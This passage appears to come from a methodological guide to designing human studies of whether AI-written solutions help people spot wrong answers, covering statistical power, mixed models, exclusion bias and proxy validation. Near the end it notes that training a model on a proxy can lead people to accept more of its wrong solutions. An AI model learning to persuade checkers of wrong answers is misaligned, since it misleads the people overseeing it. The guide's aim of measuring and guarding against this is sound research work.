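> variance of the measured difference ≈ 0.49 ÷ 385 + 0.15² ÷ number of wrong answers

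The first part comes from the readers and shrinks as the company recruits more of them. The second comes from the choice of answers, and more readers don't reduce it. This gives roughly the following power:

| Wrong answers in the study | 125 people per condition | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 47% |
| 20 | 53% | 85% |
| 40 | 65% | 99% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99% |

With only eight wrong answers, the study would probably miss the effect no matter how many people took part. The company should use 100 wrong answers, which would give the study 80% power with about 150 people per condition. Palod and colleagues paid $5 for a perfect score, and at that rate 300 people would cost at most $1,500 before recruitment fees.

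No participant has to judge all 100 items. Judd and colleagues recommend giving different groups of people different items when each judgement takes a lot of effort. If 30 people judge 15 items each, splitting them into three groups of ten with different items lets the study cover 45 items instead of 15 with the same amount of work.

The analysis has to allow for both samples as well. A mixed model does this by estimating how much people and items vary. For this study, it could take the form:

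> log-odds of accepting = average + effect of seeing the solution + this reader's leniency + this answer's plausibility + how much this answer's solution helps or misleads

Without the last term, the model assumes that every solution helps equally, and the result will look more certain than it is. The power of such a model is difficult to calculate by formula, so researchers usually simulate data with the expected effect many times and count how often the analysis detects it. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), which had judges rate simulated patients, used 300 such simulations to decide how many judges it needed.

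Leaving a source of variation out of the analysis can change a study's conclusions. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed a dataset of people's ratings with a model that allowed for differences between items. Every significant effect disappeared when the model also allowed for differences between the people. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgements, made 8,387 measurements on 63 items. Measurements on the same item had a correlation of only 0.066, but this made the full set only as informative as about 870 independent measurements.

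### Order, practice and fatigue

Each person in the company's study takes part in only one condition, seeing either solutions or answers alone. Judd and colleagues point out that a study usually has more statistical power if everyone takes part in both conditions, because differences between people then cancel out. But what people learn in one condition can carry over to the other. The students in Zhu and colleagues' study alternated between the two, starting with a solution, so each answer-only problem came straight after a problem with a solution. If reading solutions reminded students of useful methods, it could have raised their answer-only scores and made the solutions look less helpful than they were.

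The company should shuffle the eight problems separately for each reader, so that practice and tiredness affect all the answers equally. Two practice problems and a session of about 20 minutes would limit both effects. The company should also run both conditions over the same days, unlike Kirchner and colleagues' pilot, which was flawed because raters saw later versions of the model only after weeks of practice. Readers shouldn't learn whether their verdicts were right until the end, because feedback could teach them to reject more. Afterwards, the company can compare readers' first four verdicts with their last four to see whether anything changed.

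### How exclusions can create an effect

Teams often remove participants who don't seem to have tried. Suppose the company drops everyone who accepted all eight answers. In the baseline condition, 5 of the 125 people did so, and the rest accepted 48% of the wrong answers. In the other condition, 20 people accepted everything because they found the solutions persuasive, and the rest accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Overall, people accepted about 50% of the wrong answers in both conditions, so the solutions made no difference. Without those 25 people, the rates are 48% and 40%, and the solutions seem to help because the rule removed the people who were misled by them.

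Screening people before the study is safer because the condition can't affect who passes. Wen and colleagues did this, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. The raters who remained judged outputs from both before and after training, so the screening shouldn't favour either version.

People who quit cause a similar problem. In Lim and colleagues' study, 64 people started and the analysis included 50. Everyone was meant to see all six formats, so the dropouts probably did little to favour any one format. In the company's study, though, impatient people might quit more often when the solutions are long, leaving a more patient group in that condition. The company should report how many people left each condition and check whether the result would hold if those people had accepted every wrong answer they hadn't yet judged.

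The company can also bias the result by removing items. If nearly everyone misjudges an answer, its label may be wrong, but the solution may also be unusually persuasive. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should recheck the labels. Even an exclusion rule set in advance limits what a study can show. Lim and colleagues required GPT-5 to solve each problem in all six formats, which ruled out 113 of 140 candidate problems, so their results may not apply to problems the model finds hard. The company should publish its exclusion rules, main outcome and analysis before it collects any data, so that readers can tell which decisions it made beforehand.

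### How to validate a proxy

The company may want to replace future studies with a proxy, such as the length of a solution or a model judge's score for clarity. To test the proxy, the company needs both the proxy's value and human verdicts for the same solutions.

A study also needs enough verdicts on each solution. The study above has about six per wrong answer in each condition, which is enough to compare the conditions but too few to estimate the acceptance rate of a single answer precisely. Suppose the true acceptance rates average 40% and vary between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points. With six verdicts per answer, even a perfect proxy would correlate with the measured rates at only about 0.74. With three, the minimum Zhu and colleagues aimed for, the correlation would be 0.61, and with 30 it would be 0.93. A low correlation may therefore be due to noisy human data rather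 than a bad proxy.

#### Does the proxy add anything to difficulty?

Hard problems tend to need long solutions, and people misjudge answers to hard problems more often. Length could therefore predict false acceptance even if it doesn't affect how well people check. The baseline condition helps distinguish the effect of length from that of difficulty, because it shows how often a separate group accepted each answer without seeing the solution.

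A partial correlation measures how closely the proxy and acceptance are related after allowing for difficulty. If r is the ordinary correlation between each pair:

> partial correlation = (r[proxy, acceptance] − r[proxy, difficulty] × r[difficulty, acceptance]) ÷ √((1 − r[proxy, difficulty]²) × (1 − r[difficulty, acceptance]²))

Suppose length has a correlation of 0.5 with acceptance and 0.6 with difficulty, and difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with acceptance. The partial correlation between length and acceptance, controlling for difficulty, is then only 0.14, so length adds little to what difficulty already predicts. If the baseline measures difficulty imprecisely, some of that remaining correlation may still be due to difficulty.

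*ChiEngMixBench* (2026), a test of how models mix Chinese and English technical terms, makes this kind of comparison. Its main score had partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.44 with human ratings after controlling for a simpler score. The paper calls these correlations "positive but modest".

#### Ranking models or checking single solutions

A proxy may show which model's solutions are easiest to check without showing which individual solutions people will misjudge. Suppose three models each write three wrong solutions. A judge scores each solution for clarity from 0 to 10, and readers look for the errors.

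| Model | Clarity scores | Readers who caught each error | Average clarity | Average caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 50%, 40%, 30% | 3 | 40% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 65%, 55%, 45% | 5 | 55% |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 80%, 70%, 60% | 7 | 70% |

The proxy ranks the models perfectly, but within each model, people catch fewer errors in the solutions with higher scores. If the company chose model C and sent its least clear solution, by the proxy's scores, to a second reader, it would send the one whose error people caught most often. The correlation across all nine solutions is 0.50, and because it is positive, it doesn't reveal this problem. The company should therefore calculate the correlation within each model as well as between the models' averages. Roytburg and colleagues similarly report how well their model judges agree separately for single traces and for whole models.

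A useless proxy can rank models correctly by chance. There are only six ways to rank three models, so it would get the order right one time in six. The order may also depend on which questions the study happened to use. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a test's questions as a sample from a larger population. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that accounting for this in a comparison of six models can change which differences in rank are credible.

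#### New readers, new solutions and a model trained on the proxy

If the proxy passes these tests, the company should freeze the proxy's formula and any cut-off, then try it on new readers and new solutions. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new but comparable items in any replication, and often more of them, because the first result may depend on peculiarities of the original items.

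A company that plans to train models on the proxy also needs to test how that training affects people's judgments. It can train a small model to score well on the proxy, then check whether people accept more of the model's wrong solutions than they did before training. The reward Wen and colleagues used for programs tracked raters' verdicts well but would have failed this test. To keep the comparison fair, the team drew most of its questions from those that the model got right both before and after training, or wrong both times.

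A cheaper first check is to have the model write several solutions to each problem and show people the one with the best proxy score. Zhu and colleagues tried this with model judges instead of people, choosing one of five solutions to each competition maths problem. Choosing the shortest solution rather than a random one lowered v_bal, their measure of verifiability, by 0.10 for Tulu 3.1 but raised it by 0.05 for OLMo 2. A company that tested length on only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.
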